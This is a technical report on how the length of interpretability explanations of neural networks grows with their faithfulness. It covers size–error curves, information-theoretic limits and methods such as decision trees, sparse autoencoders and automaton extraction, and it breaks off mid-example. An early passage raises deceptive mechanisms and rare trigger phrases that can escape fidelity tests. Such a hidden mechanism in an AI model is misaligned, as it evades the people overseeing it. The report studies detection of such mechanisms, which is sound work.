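# How the size of an explanation grows with its faithfulness across interpretability methods

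## How the size and the faithfulness of an explanation are measured

An explanation of a neural network is a description, simpler in form than the network, that is meant to reproduce some of the network's behaviour or inner workings. It may be a handful of rules, a diagram of interacting parts, a short program or a paragraph of English. In interpretability, the branch of AI research that produces such explanations, a closer match to the network usually requires a longer description. How much longer depends on the kind of explanation, and comparing different kinds requires common measures of size and error.

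A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training starts with random values and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to improve the network's outputs on example data. When the trained network runs on an input, each layer turns one list of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and they change with the input while the parameters stay fixed.

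Language models use a network called a transformer. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token (768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019). Each layer updates these numbers by adding its output to them. The layer's attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token.

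Anyone with the model's parameters can inspect every number in this computation and still have no idea why the model gave a particular answer. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research compares making such systems to growing something rather than designing it. According to the same article, every frontier lab, meaning every company that builds the most capable models, now has a team trying to find out what its AI is doing.

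A rough explanation is good enough for some of that work. Somebody can correct a common fault, for example, without understanding the rest of the model. But a rough explanation may not be enough to show that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users, because the mechanism may sit in the part that the explanation omits. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda asks "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" and wonders whether one would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. One commenter replied that 99.9% would be enough, since one could run the understood part alone and discard the rest. Others doubted that anyone is close. One put existing explanations at more like 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model that they address, and another worried about what might emerge from a long tail of heuristics that each make sense individually. These percentages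 have no agreed meaning unless the quantity being measured is specified.

### The size–error curve

Let f be the network, g a candidate explanation that also turns inputs into outputs, and δ the largest error that a reader will accept. The description length of g is the number of bits needed to write g down in a stated code. The size–error curve gives, for each δ, the least description length of any explanation whose error is at most δ:

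κ_f(δ) = min { length(g) : error(f, g) ≤ δ }

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines both this function and ε_f(k), the least error attainable with k bits. Each function determines the other. The first never increases as δ grows, because any explanation that meets a strict error limit also meets a looser one.

Rao measures length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a given function. No procedure can compute that quantity in general, so in practice a researcher picks one kind of explanation, searches for good examples of it and plots the best ones. The result is an upper limit on κ, because the search may have missed a shorter explanation with the same error, or a shorter one may exist only among other kinds of explanation.

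An older approach, the minimum description length principle, adds size and error together. Under this principle, the best theory of some data minimises the length of the theory plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the data from it. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply this to networks, treating the explanation as the theory and its departures from the network as the corrections. But they fix a threshold of faithfulness and look for the least complex explanation that meets it, rather than minimising the sum. This amounts to picking one δ and finding one point on the curve. They use a threshold because the network's behaviour is available exactly, whereas a scientist with noisy measurements must guess how much of the misfit is noise.

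### What counts as error

The formula does not specify how to measure error, and the choice can completely change the answer. Average error is the expected disagreement between f and g over some distribution of inputs, and worst-case error is the largest disagreement on any input. As Rao notes, the average can never exceed the worst case, so a bound on worst-case error also bounds average error, but a bound on average error does not bound the worst case. Fidelity, the share of inputs on which the explanation and the network give the same output, is an average measure. An explanation with 99.99% fidelity over a million prompts still disagrees with the network on a hundred of them. If a model misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger phrase, those hundred may be the only prompts of interest. If the test prompts never include the phrase, measured fidelity can be perfect even when the explanation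 misses the misbehavior.

Both of these compare outputs, so they measure behavioural faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, contrast this with explanatory faithfulness, which this report calls internal faithfulness. They hold that a network that generalises already contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour in the computations it performs over its learned representations, and that the researcher's task is to extract this explanation. An explanation is internally faithful over a given data distribution to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's activations there.

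To see why the difference matters, suppose a network adds two-digit numbers correctly. A lookup table of all the sums reproduces its outputs, and so does the schoolbook method of carrying digits. The two explanations match the network's behaviour equally well on two-digit numbers but give opposite predictions for three-digit numbers, and we can only tell which is right by looking inside the network. Real cases can be harder. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recounts a dispute in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and arrived at contradictory mechanisms that both seemed valid.

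Internal faithfulness is also loosely defined. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with Dmitry Vaintrob that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose the metric that defines precision. Matching activations layer by layer further assumes that layers are the right units for dividing up the network. Gauderis and colleagues doubt this because some mechanisms spread over several layers. They ask instead that the explanation of each component be detailed enough to rebuild that component within a tolerance. Small errors in the components can still add up across a deep network, so a tolerance for each component does not directly limit the error of the whole.

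Scope is a separate choice. A global explanation covers all inputs of interest, while a local one covers a single input or a small region around it. Local explanations can be much simpler because they have less to account for. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the formulas in use and found that some papers gave the same name to different quantities, or different names to the same quantity. Two reported figures for "faithfulness" therefore can't be compared without knowing which error each one measures and over which inputs.

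### From counts to bits

Few papers report bits. Most count parts, and the natural part differs by method, as the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) documents for trees, rules, graphs and text. The kinds of explanation in the coming sections use these units:

| Kind of explanation | Size of the whole | Size of the part in use on one input |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton: a machine that changes state by a table as it takes in symbols | states and table entries | one table entry per symbol |
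| Rule list | rules and their conditions | conditions checked until a rule applies |
| Decision tree | leaves, or all nodes | checks along one path |
| Sparse autoencoder: a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions (latents) from a long list | latents in the list | active latents |
| Circuit: a subset of the network's components and connections | components and edges | usually the same edges for every input of the task |
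| Attribution graph: a diagram of influences for one prompt | no whole-model version | nodes and edges |
| Proof about the model's outputs | steps needed to check it | no separate part |
| Parameter decomposition: the parameters split into simpler pieces | pieces | pieces active on the input |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi object to measuring simplicity by the number of entities because a count gives an intricate part the same weight as a trivial one. Measuring size in bits avoids this problem but requires choosing a code. Singling out one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits.

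Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, give a table of 14 Saturday mornings, each described by outlook (sunny, overcast or rain), temperature, humidity (high or normal) and wind, and marked as suitable (P) or unsuitable (N) for some activity. A decision tree can classify all 14 correctly. It first tests the outlook and labels overcast mornings P. For sunny mornings, it then tests humidity, with N for high and P for normal. For rainy mornings, it tests the wind, with N for windy and P for calm.

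The tree's encoding starts at the top and uses one bit at each node to mark it as a test or a leaf, which takes 8 bits for three tests and five leaves. Each leaf needs one more bit for its class, P or N, which adds 5. Naming the attribute in the first test takes 2 bits, because there are four possibilities. Each of the two lower tests uses one of the remaining three attributes, which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits to name, so naming all three tests takes 5.17 bits. The total is 8 + 5 + 5.17 = 18.17 bits.

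If the 14 mornings stand in for the inputs of a network, the same code prices smaller trees too:

| Tree | Bits | Mornings wrong | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf: always P | 2 | 5 | 64% |
| Humidity only | 7 | 4 | 71% |
| Outlook only | 9 | 4 | 71% |
| Outlook, then humidity if sunny | 13.59 | 2 | 86% |
| Full tree | 18.17 | 0 | 100% |

Apart from the third row, this is a small example of a size–error curve. Pruning the full tree back to its first test leaves the outlook tree, but the humidity tree has the same error and is two bits smaller. Someone who only pruned the full tree would therefore have overestimated κ at that error.

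Listing the 14 answers directly takes 14 bits, fewer than the full tree. Quinlan and Rivest's method rejects every tree here except the single leaf, because in so small a table, describing the splits takes more bits than they save. The measured size also depends on the code used to describe trees. The description of a numerical test such as "age under 40" must include the number 40, and an inefficient code for trees makes small trees look better than they are.

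A similar rule applies to parts chosen from a fixed set. Naming k of E possible edges takes log₂(E choose k) bits, where "E choose k" is the number of ways to choose them. The same formula applies to the active latents of a sparse autoencoder. Picking 32 latents out of 4,000 takes about 265 bits. If the latents come in blocks of four that switch on together, picking 8 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 64 bits. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses this reduction to argue for such blocks in explanations of vision models. None of these figures includes the bits needed to describe what each edge or latent does.

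### The whole and the part in use

The two size columns in the table of units can rank two explanations in opposite orders. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025), the size of a whole decision tree corresponds to its number of leaves, and a single input needs at most as many checks as the tree's depth. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves classifies any input in ten yes-or-no checks, while a lopsided tree with 21 leaves can need twenty.

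In a rule list, explaining a decision made by the fifth rule also requires explaining why the first four did not apply, so *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) counts the conditions of all five. If no rule applies, the explanation for that input is the entire list.

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proves that the path through a tree can be arbitrarily longer than a logically sufficient reason for the same prediction, so path length may overstate how much a reader needs. In *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) shorten explanations further by accepting reasons that guarantee the prediction only with a chosen probability. Varying that probability gives a small size–error curve for a single input.

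*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives an upper bound of L₀(B + log₂ D) on the bits needed to describe one token's activations with a sparse autoencoder. Here L₀ is the number of active latents, D is the total number of latents, and B is the number of bits used to record each active latent's strength. For one GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and B = 7, the bound is 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 bits for sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision. The comparison somewhat favors the autoencoder, because it recovers only 93% of the variance.

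Giving every possible 128-token text its own latent lowers L₀ to 1, but the list of latents then has 50,257 to the power 128 entries, and naming one of them takes about 1,999 bits. The formula gives a total of about 2,006 bits. (The paper prints 13,993, which is 7 times 1,999, but the formula adds the two numbers.) Either way, the description with one active latent is longer than the one with 65. The per-token figures also exclude the list itself. A list of 25,000 directions with 768 numbers each contains 19.2 million numbers, which a person would also have to take in to understand the whole.

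### Three shapes of curve

The tree reached zero error while still small. A curve of this shape means that the network does something simple on these inputs and that this kind of explanation can express it.

In the second shape, error falls as a power of size: error = C·n^(−α), where n is the size, C is a constant and α sets how fast returns diminish. On a log-log plot this is a straight line with slope −α. Halving the error requires multiplying the size by 2^(1/α), which is 2 when α = 1, 4 when α = 0.5 and 32 when α = 0.2. At α = 0.2, an explanation of 1,000 parts with 10% error would need 32,000 parts to reach 5%, about a million to reach 2.5%, and 100 million to reach 1%.

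Small exponents arise easily, for example when we explain a smooth function of five variables by cutting its input space into boxes and stating one value per box. Halving the error requires halving the width of the boxes in all five directions, which takes 32 times as many boxes. For smooth functions, Rao derives bounds of this type, in which size grows polynomially in the inverse of the error and exponentially in the number of input dimensions.

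In the third shape, the error levels off above zero, however large the explanation grows. A summary by the physics and AI institute IAIFI of work by Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark reports that sparse autoencoders fail to capture part of the activation no matter how many latents one finds. A floor is always a limit of the method, because a network's own parameters describe the network with zero error. The unrestricted curve therefore reaches zero, at the latest at the length of the network itself. Over a short range of sizes, a floor and a power law can look alike, so extrapolating from a few points is risky.

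### A measured case

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, searched for the shortest adequate explanations of formulas, which are much simpler than neural networks. A program had fitted the formulas to five datasets, and each formula had between 3 and 17 nodes (variables, constants or operations). Llama 3 8B described each formula in English, and a second copy of the model tried to reconstruct the formula from that description alone. The researchers compared the recovered formula with the original on 200 random inputs and accepted the description if the largest difference was within 2% of the data's standard deviation. Otherwise they asked for more detail, using five levels that ranged from a one-sentence trend to a term-by-term account.

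Of 250 runs, 84% passed at some level, and 57% had passed by the second level. Formulas with more nodes tended to need more detail, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.28, or about 8% of the variation). In four of the five datasets, the level needed varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between different formulas.

The weak correlation therefore reflects the language model more than the formulas. The size measure is also coarse because it counts levels of detail, not words or bits. Runs that never passed have no level, so the correlation leaves them out. They were most common (38%) on the dataset with the longest formulas, so leaving them out probably weakens the correlation further. The worst of 200 sampled points is also only an estimate of the true worst case.

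On a dataset where the formulas explained at most 30% of the variance, 90% of runs still passed. The texts were faithful to the formulas even though the formulas fitted the data poorly.

### Short is not the same as understandable

Subhash and colleagues define the complexity of an explanation as the mental effort it requires of the user, but observe that nearly all the formulas in the literature measure size instead. Size is a convenient but imperfect substitute for effort. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the document it encodes but, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, does not obviously help anyone understand it.

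Experiments with people give mixed results on whether shorter explanations are better. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2018 study of 100 participants in which longer explanations slowed readers down and left them less satisfied. Fürnkranz (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected about 3,000 judgments of rules and found no strong preference for short ones, and in some domains a weak preference for longer ones. Both results can hold because Fürnkranz asked which rule seemed more plausible, and a more plausible rule is not necessarily easier to use.

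In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether people could predict an algorithm's rankings. They showed 1,250 people a social media feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining the ranking, and asked which of two new posts the algorithm would place higher. People predicted some algorithms built on large language models well, but did little better than chance on some that only counted terms. Their accuracy depended on whether the ranking followed a single concept that they already had and applied in the same way as the algorithm.

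This result is consistent with measuring explanations by description length, because a description's length always depends on the code used to write it. A reader who has the concept of politics needs only the words "puts political posts first", while a reader without it needs a very long list of word weights. Gauderis and colleagues similarly say that an explanation's complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and abilities. The explanation can be shortened this way only where the network's behaviour matches a concept the reader has. Otherwise, the reader must take in the long version or accept a larger error.

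## The smallest explanation that information theory allows

The language of an explanation affects its length only up to a point. If a diagram or an English text is precise enough for a program to interpret, then it and the interpreter together form a program in an ordinary programming language. The interpreter's length is the same for every network. Kolmogorov complexity therefore sets a minimum length, up to a constant, for every kind of explanation.

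### Why an exact explanation cannot be short

Let K(f) be the Kolmogorov complexity of a network f, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. If an explanation g gives the same output as f on every input, then any program that computes g also computes f, so no program for g can be shorter than K(f) bits. An explanation with fewer than K(f) bits therefore gives a wrong output on at least one input. Rao calls this the complexity gap theorem. On the size–error curve, it means that κ_f(0) = K(f).

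The theorem covers only the end of the curve where the explanation makes no errors. A network that takes 20 yes-or-no answers has 1,048,576 possible inputs, so an explanation that is wrong on one of them has an average error of about one in a million. The theorem doesn't rule out a network for which allowing that one error cuts the explanation to a hundredth of its length.

K(f) can also be far below the size of the parameter file. Suppose a program generates sums of small numbers and trains a network on them, starting from a fixed random seed. Anyone with the code and the seed can rebuild every parameter exactly, so K(f) is at most their combined length, even if the network has billions of parameters. This method doesn't give a useful bound for a language model, because the training text is much larger than the model. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues,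 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes, whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes.

The training code in the first example is a short and exact description of the network, but it would not help anyone understand it. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it does not count the whole training run that a reader would have to repeat to use the code. Finzi and colleagues (2026) similarly object that Kolmogorov complexity, as a measure of what one can learn from data, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. K(f) also depends only on behaviour, so two networks that compute the same function by different mechanisms get the same explanation, as Gauderis and colleagues point out.

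Researchers can search for short programs when the network is small. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates transformers with one to four layers into RASP, a small programming language whose instructions correspond to operations that a transformer can perform. The researchers varied how strongly the search favoured sparse solutions and measured how program length changed with the rate at which the program matched the network. They accepted the shortest program with a match rate of at least 90%. That program's length is an upper limit on κ at 10% error, but not on K(f), because a program that is sometimes wrong does not compute f.

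### A function with no pattern

For one kind of function, we can calculate the whole curve. Take a function that answers yes or no to each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs of n bits, and suppose that a coin flip settled every answer. For almost every such function, and any error δ below one half,

κ_f(δ) ≈ (1 − H(δ)) · 2ⁿ, where H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ)

H is the binary entropy, which rises from 0 at δ = 0 to 1 at δ = 1/2.

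The formula comes from counting. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, and so fewer than that many explanations of that size. Each explanation is within error δ of at most 2^(H(δ)·2ⁿ) functions, because there are at most that many ways to choose which answers it gets wrong. There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions in all, so explanations of at most k bits can cover most of them only if k is at least about (1 − H(δ))·2ⁿ. Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression shows that this many bits are also enough, apart from a small correction.

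With n = 20, the curve looks like this:

| Error allowed | Bits needed | Share of the full table of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30,000 | 3% |
| 25% | 198,000 | 19% |
| 10% | 557,000 | 53% |
| 5% | 748,000 | 71% |
| 1% | 964,000 | 92% |
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 100% |

Accepting some error saves little here. An explanation that is right 99% of the time needs 92% as many bits as a list of all the answers. It makes about 10,500 mistakes and saves about 85,000 bits, or about eight bits per mistake.

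Rao states a much stronger theorem about the same functions, that the error is at least 1/4 for every explanation size up to almost 2ⁿ bits. This cannot be right, because an explanation can store the answers to half of the inputs and, for all the others, give whichever answer is more common among them. This takes about half of 2ⁿ bits, and the error is at most 1/4 and usually slightly less.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Rao shows that a fixed explanation matches more than three quarters of the answers with probability at most e^(−2ⁿ/8), then multiplies this bound by the number of explanations, 2^(k+1). The product is small only while k is below about 0.18·2ⁿ, because (log₂ e)/8 ≈ 0.18. For n = 20 that limit is about 189,000 bits, close to the 198,000 in the table, whereas the theorem as stated gives more than a million. The corrected theorem still shows that a random function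 has no short, accurate explanation.

### Smooth functions and the number of dimensions

Most networks behave more regularly than coin flips, and smoothness is a common way to express this. Suppose the input is d numbers between 0 and 1, and changing every number by at most r changes the output by at most L·r. Stating one value per box, as before, then takes about (L/δ)^d boxes. Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov showed in 1959 that no method can do substantially better on every function of this kind.

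A smooth function can have a small bump in each box, pointing either up or down and just tall enough that no explanation can be within δ of both versions. Every combination of ups and downs is a permissible smooth function, so an explanation has to record at least one bit per box. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the minimum size of the explanation does too. Rao also gives a lower limit for smooth functions, but it rearranges to only about d·log₂(L/δ) bits, which grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

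With L = 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, the boxes can be 0.2 wide, so there are five along each dimension. Two dimensions need 25 boxes, ten need about 9.8 million, and a hundred need about 8 × 10⁶⁹. Halving the permitted error in ten dimensions raises the number to 10 billion.

These figures are for the hardest function to explain that the smoothness condition permits. No actual network needs an explanation of 10⁶⁹ bits, because its parameter file is far shorter. So for inputs with many dimensions, we can infer almost nothing from smoothness alone about how long the explanation of a particular network must be.

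The growth is usually even slower for real data. A photograph has a million or more pixel values, but arbitrary combinations of values look like static, and recognisable photographs occupy a tiny part of the space. If the inputs lie on a surface with fewer dimensions, the explanation only has to cover the boxes that the surface passes through, and their number grows with the surface's dimension. Rao's example is data with 1,000 measured dimensions that lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, which lowers the exponent from 1,000 to 10. This reduction applies to average error over that data. The explanation may be completely wrong away from the surface, and an attacker can choose inputs there to make a network fail.

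### The parts that a short explanation leaves out

Some explanations look shorter than these limits allow because the count leaves out part of what they need. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers explanations that someone without the original network must be able to run on inputs and check for correct outputs. The full size of such an explanation includes any decoders and adapters that translate inputs and outputs, the selectors that determine which local rule applies where, the corrections for cases the rules get wrong, and the certificate used for checking.

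The paper describes the behaviour to be explained as a finite set of inputs with their outputs. It proves that any exact and checkable package can be converted into a program that reproduces this set, so the package can't be smaller than the shortest such program by more than a constant overhead. In experiments on various models, the visible explanation was much smaller than the whole package.

For the random function with n = 20, an explanation with 10% error takes 557,000 bits. Making it exact requires a list of the roughly 105,000 inputs it gets wrong, which takes about 492,000 bits when coded efficiently. The total is 1,048,576 bits, the same as for the plain table of answers. Local rules don't help either, because although every input has a perfect one-word explanation, "yes" or "no", the selector that picks the word is the function itself.

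Rao's result on local explanations has a similar gap. It gives a length of about log(Lr/δ) bits for an explanation that covers a ball of radius r around one input. This is fine when the ball is so small that the output hardly changes inside it. For larger balls, the proof uses a program that looks up the right value for each subregion, but the bit count omits those values. There are on the order of (Lr/δ)^d subregions, so the values can take far more bits than everything that was counted.

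Under the conference theorem, an approximate explanation can still be much shorter if its errors follow a simple pattern, and so can a set of local explanations if a simple rule selects among them. The theorem also doesn't apply to an auditor who has the network, since the auditor can run it to get the outputs and use the explanation for other purposes.

### Performance, faithfulness and length

The limits so far concern a network's function, whatever the quality of its answers. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect explanation length to performance. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that a model gives to the output y on input x. Let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x, and let ℓ be the length in bits of an explanation of the model's behaviour on x. Their main theorem, written for a binary code, is

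−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output. The same inequality holds on average over any distribution of inputs and correct outputs.

The first term is small when the model gives the correct output a high probability. A completely faithful explanation lets the reader calculate all the model's probabilities, and a code based on those probabilities can encode y in about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. Together, the explanation and the code word form a program that produces y from x, and no such program can be shorter than C(y|x). The logarithmic term accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

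Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. An explanation is completely faithful, by their definition, only if a fixed program can recover every one of the model's probabilities from it to any desired precision, so rounding 0.7312 to 0.73 fails. They require an interpretable explanation only to be short, which is necessary but not sufficient for interpretability. They cite the record for memorising digits of pi, which is 70,000 digits or at most 233,000 bits, as evidence that people cannot absorb long patternless text. The table of answers for the 20-bit random function is four and a half times as long.

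The inequality is weaker for single answers than Suzuki and Wang suggest when they advise regulators to assume that explanations of AI will always be incomplete. A program can produce y by printing it, so C(y|x) is at most the length of y plus a constant. The theorem therefore never requires the explanation of one answer to be much longer than the answer, and for a yes-or-no question it requires practically nothing. It can require more when the output is long, as when a million questions and their answers are taken together. Suzuki and Wang suggest adding the network's internal values to its output, which extends the limit to internal faithfulness. Like the complexity gap theorem, this one covers only exact explanations. Suzuki and Wang leave partial faithfulness and running time to future work.

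### Explaining one decision

An explanation can be very short if it has to cover only one decision and may occasionally be wrong. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) studies explanations made up of a few features of the input. A set of features is an ε-error certificate for a decision if fixing those features at their values in that input and choosing all the others at random changes the decision with probability at most ε.

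Suppose a rule takes 101 bits and outputs yes if the first bit, x₁, is 1 and at least 35 of the other 100 bits are also 1. If each of the other bits is independently 1 with probability one half, fewer than 35 of them will be 1 in only about 0.09% of cases. So when the output is yes, the explanation "because x₁ is 1" is almost always sufficient. An explanation that guarantees a yes must include x₁ and 35 other bits that are 1, for a total of 36 bits.

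| Features fixed | Chance that the answer changes |
|---|---|
| x₁ only | 0.09% |
| x₁ and 5 other ones | 0.009% |
| x₁ and 10 other ones | 0.0005% |
| x₁ and 20 other ones | 0.00000016% |
| x₁ and 35 other ones | 0 |

The last 15 features remove an error of less than two in a billion. The difference in size between approximate and error-free certificates can be even larger. Blanc and colleagues note that it is easy to construct functions that have a one-feature certificate at 1% error but need every feature for an error-free one.

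These small errors depend on the assumption about the other bits. If each is 1 with probability 0.35, the explanation "because x₁ is 1" fails about 46% of the time, even though the rule is the same and the explanation would look just as convincing.

Finding a small certificate is a separate problem, because unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come close to the smallest ε-error certificate. Blanc and colleagues avoid this limit by relaxing the requirements. They let their algorithm fail on a small share of inputs, and they compare the size of its certificates with the average size of error-free certificates for the whole function. The algorithm repeatedly adds the feature that most stabilises the answer against random changes. In effect, it follows one path through a decision tree that may be too large to build in full. The size of its certificates does not depend on the number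 of input features.

A local explanation, which covers a single decision, can be harder to compute than a global one, even though it is shorter. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan et al., 2026) gives efficient methods for computing several kinds of global explanation with guarantees, including for neural networks, but shows that even highly simplified local versions are NP-hard.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, count a local explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model might behave, given the kinds of function the model could plausibly be. By this standard, many popular methods are uninformative for complex functions. A gradient, for example, gives the function's slope at one point, but a differentiable function can bend arbitrarily sharply right next to that point. Certificates, also called anchors, are uninformative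 when the model could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative if one already knows that the function's slopes and curvature are small, and anchors if one knows that the tree is shallow.

A local explanation can therefore be short partly because the reader fills in the rest with an assumption about the model. That assumption may be hard for outsiders to test. *Auditing Local Explanations Is Hard* considers auditors who can query a model for its decisions and explanations and check whether they are consistent. In high dimensions, the auditors may need an enormous number of queries. The number depends heavily on how small a region each explanation covers, because two explanations can contradict each other only where their regions overlap.

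### Memorised facts as a lower bound

If a network has memorised random data, we can calculate a lower bound on K(f). Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn. They calculated how many bits it takes to encode the data without the model, and how many it takes using the trained model's probabilities. The difference is how much information about the data the model has stored. As they enlarged the dataset, this amount rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity.

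An exact explanation of such a model gives the same probabilities, so it would shorten the data by just as much. Random data has no shorter description, so the explanation must contain the bits it removes from the data. A model with 6.86 million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, had a capacity of about 25 million bits, while its parameter file has about 110 million. No exact explanation of that model can therefore be much shorter than 23% of the file.

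Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision, so most of the additional digits stored nothing. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier estimated a lower figure, about 2 bits per parameter, from models trained on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data experiment with transformers of six widths and random labels, and found 0.78 bits per parameter, or 0.83 with the fitted line forced through zero. Each figure is the amount stored using one training procedure, and a different procedure might have stored more.

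A model trained on ordinary text may hold less memorised data than its capacity allows. Morris and colleagues found that models memorised text until they reached capacity, then began to replace memorised details with general patterns. The minimum length of an explanation depends on how much memorised information remains in the model.

Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, offers indirect evidence that a good deal does remain. Li tested language models whose sizes are public on about 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. Across 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the total count predicted factual knowledge better than the active count. Reasoning ability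 per parameter has improved quickly, but Li found no measurable improvement over time in factual recall among models of the same size.

We would expect this if skills can be compressed and isolated facts cannot. Nobody can work out the year a university was founded from general principles. If the plausible range is about 500 years, each date takes about 9 bits, and a million dates take about 9 million bits. With an ideal code, an explanation that gets a tenth of the dates wrong saves about 15% of those bits.

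## Finite automata and the number of states

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads a string one symbol at a time and changes state according to a table. It accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) point out in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* that researchers in the 1950s developed the theory of automata partly as a model of neural networks.

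A finite automaton with s states and an alphabet of k symbols has a transition table with s·k entries. Each entry takes log₂ s bits to specify one of the s states. One more bit per state marks it as accepting or rejecting, so the automaton's total size is s·k·log₂ s + s bits. An automaton with 10 states and 3 symbols takes about 110 bits.

Most work on extracting automata concerns recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which were the standard networks for language before transformers. An RNN reads a string from left to right and updates a list of numbers, called its state, after every symbol. A classifier then turns the final state into a yes or a no. The GRU and the LSTM are two common RNN designs.

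An RNN on a real computer is already a finite automaton, because each number in its state has a fixed number of bits. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) gives the resulting limit of 2^(bD) states for D numbers of b bits each. With 100 numbers of 32 bits, the limit is 2^3,200. An automaton with fewer states than the network has to merge many of the network's states.

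### Cutting the state space into cells

Christian Omlin and Lee Giles proposed a direct way to extract a finite automaton from a recurrent network in 1996. They divided the range of each number in the network's state into q equal intervals. This splits the space of possible states into cells, and each cell becomes one state of the automaton. The procedure starts in the cell that contains the network's initial state. It feeds the network each possible symbol, records which cell the new state falls into, and repeats this from every new cell. The first network state reached in a cell represents the whole cell.

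The automaton makes mistakes when two network states share a cell but lead to different answers later. A larger q reduces these mistakes but increases the number of cells, which is q^D for a state of D numbers. Omlin and Giles used networks with 8 numbers in their state, which gives 256 cells at q = 2. With 50 numbers, there would be about 10¹⁵ cells.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this method with q = 2 on GRUs that had learned random languages, each defined by a 10-state automaton over three symbols. After 1,000 seconds the procedure had not finished and had often produced more than 60,000 states. Almost no strings of 1,000 symbols had a complete path through the partial table. On those that did, agreement with the network was often above 99%, but this may only mean that almost every network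 state had its own cell.

Such an automaton can take more bits to describe than the network. An automaton with 60,000 states and three symbols takes about 2.9 million bits by the formula above. A two-layer GRU with 50 units per layer has roughly 24,000 parameters, or 750,000 bits at 32 bits each.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Weiss and colleagues used a different method, based on the L* algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown automaton by sending queries to a teacher. In a membership query, it submits a string and the teacher says whether it accepts that string. In an equivalence query, it submits a complete automaton and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies. Weiss and colleagues used the trained network as the teacher.

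Suppose a network has learned to accept balanced brackets, such as "()" and "(())". L* first tests the empty string, which the network accepts, and "(" and ")", which it rejects. L* now has one accepting and one rejecting state. To find where each symbol leads from the rejecting state, L* tests "((", which the network rejects, and "()", which it accepts.

L* now has a complete two-state automaton and presents it in an equivalence query. In this automaton, a closing bracket always leads from the rejecting state back to the accepting one, so the automaton accepts "))". The network rejects that string, which makes it a counterexample. The mistake came from treating "(" and ")" as the same state. They differ in what can follow, because a further ")" completes the first and cannot rescue the second. L* therefore adds the ending ")" to its table of answers:

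| String so far | Accepted as it stands? | Accepted after adding ")"? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| ( | no | yes |
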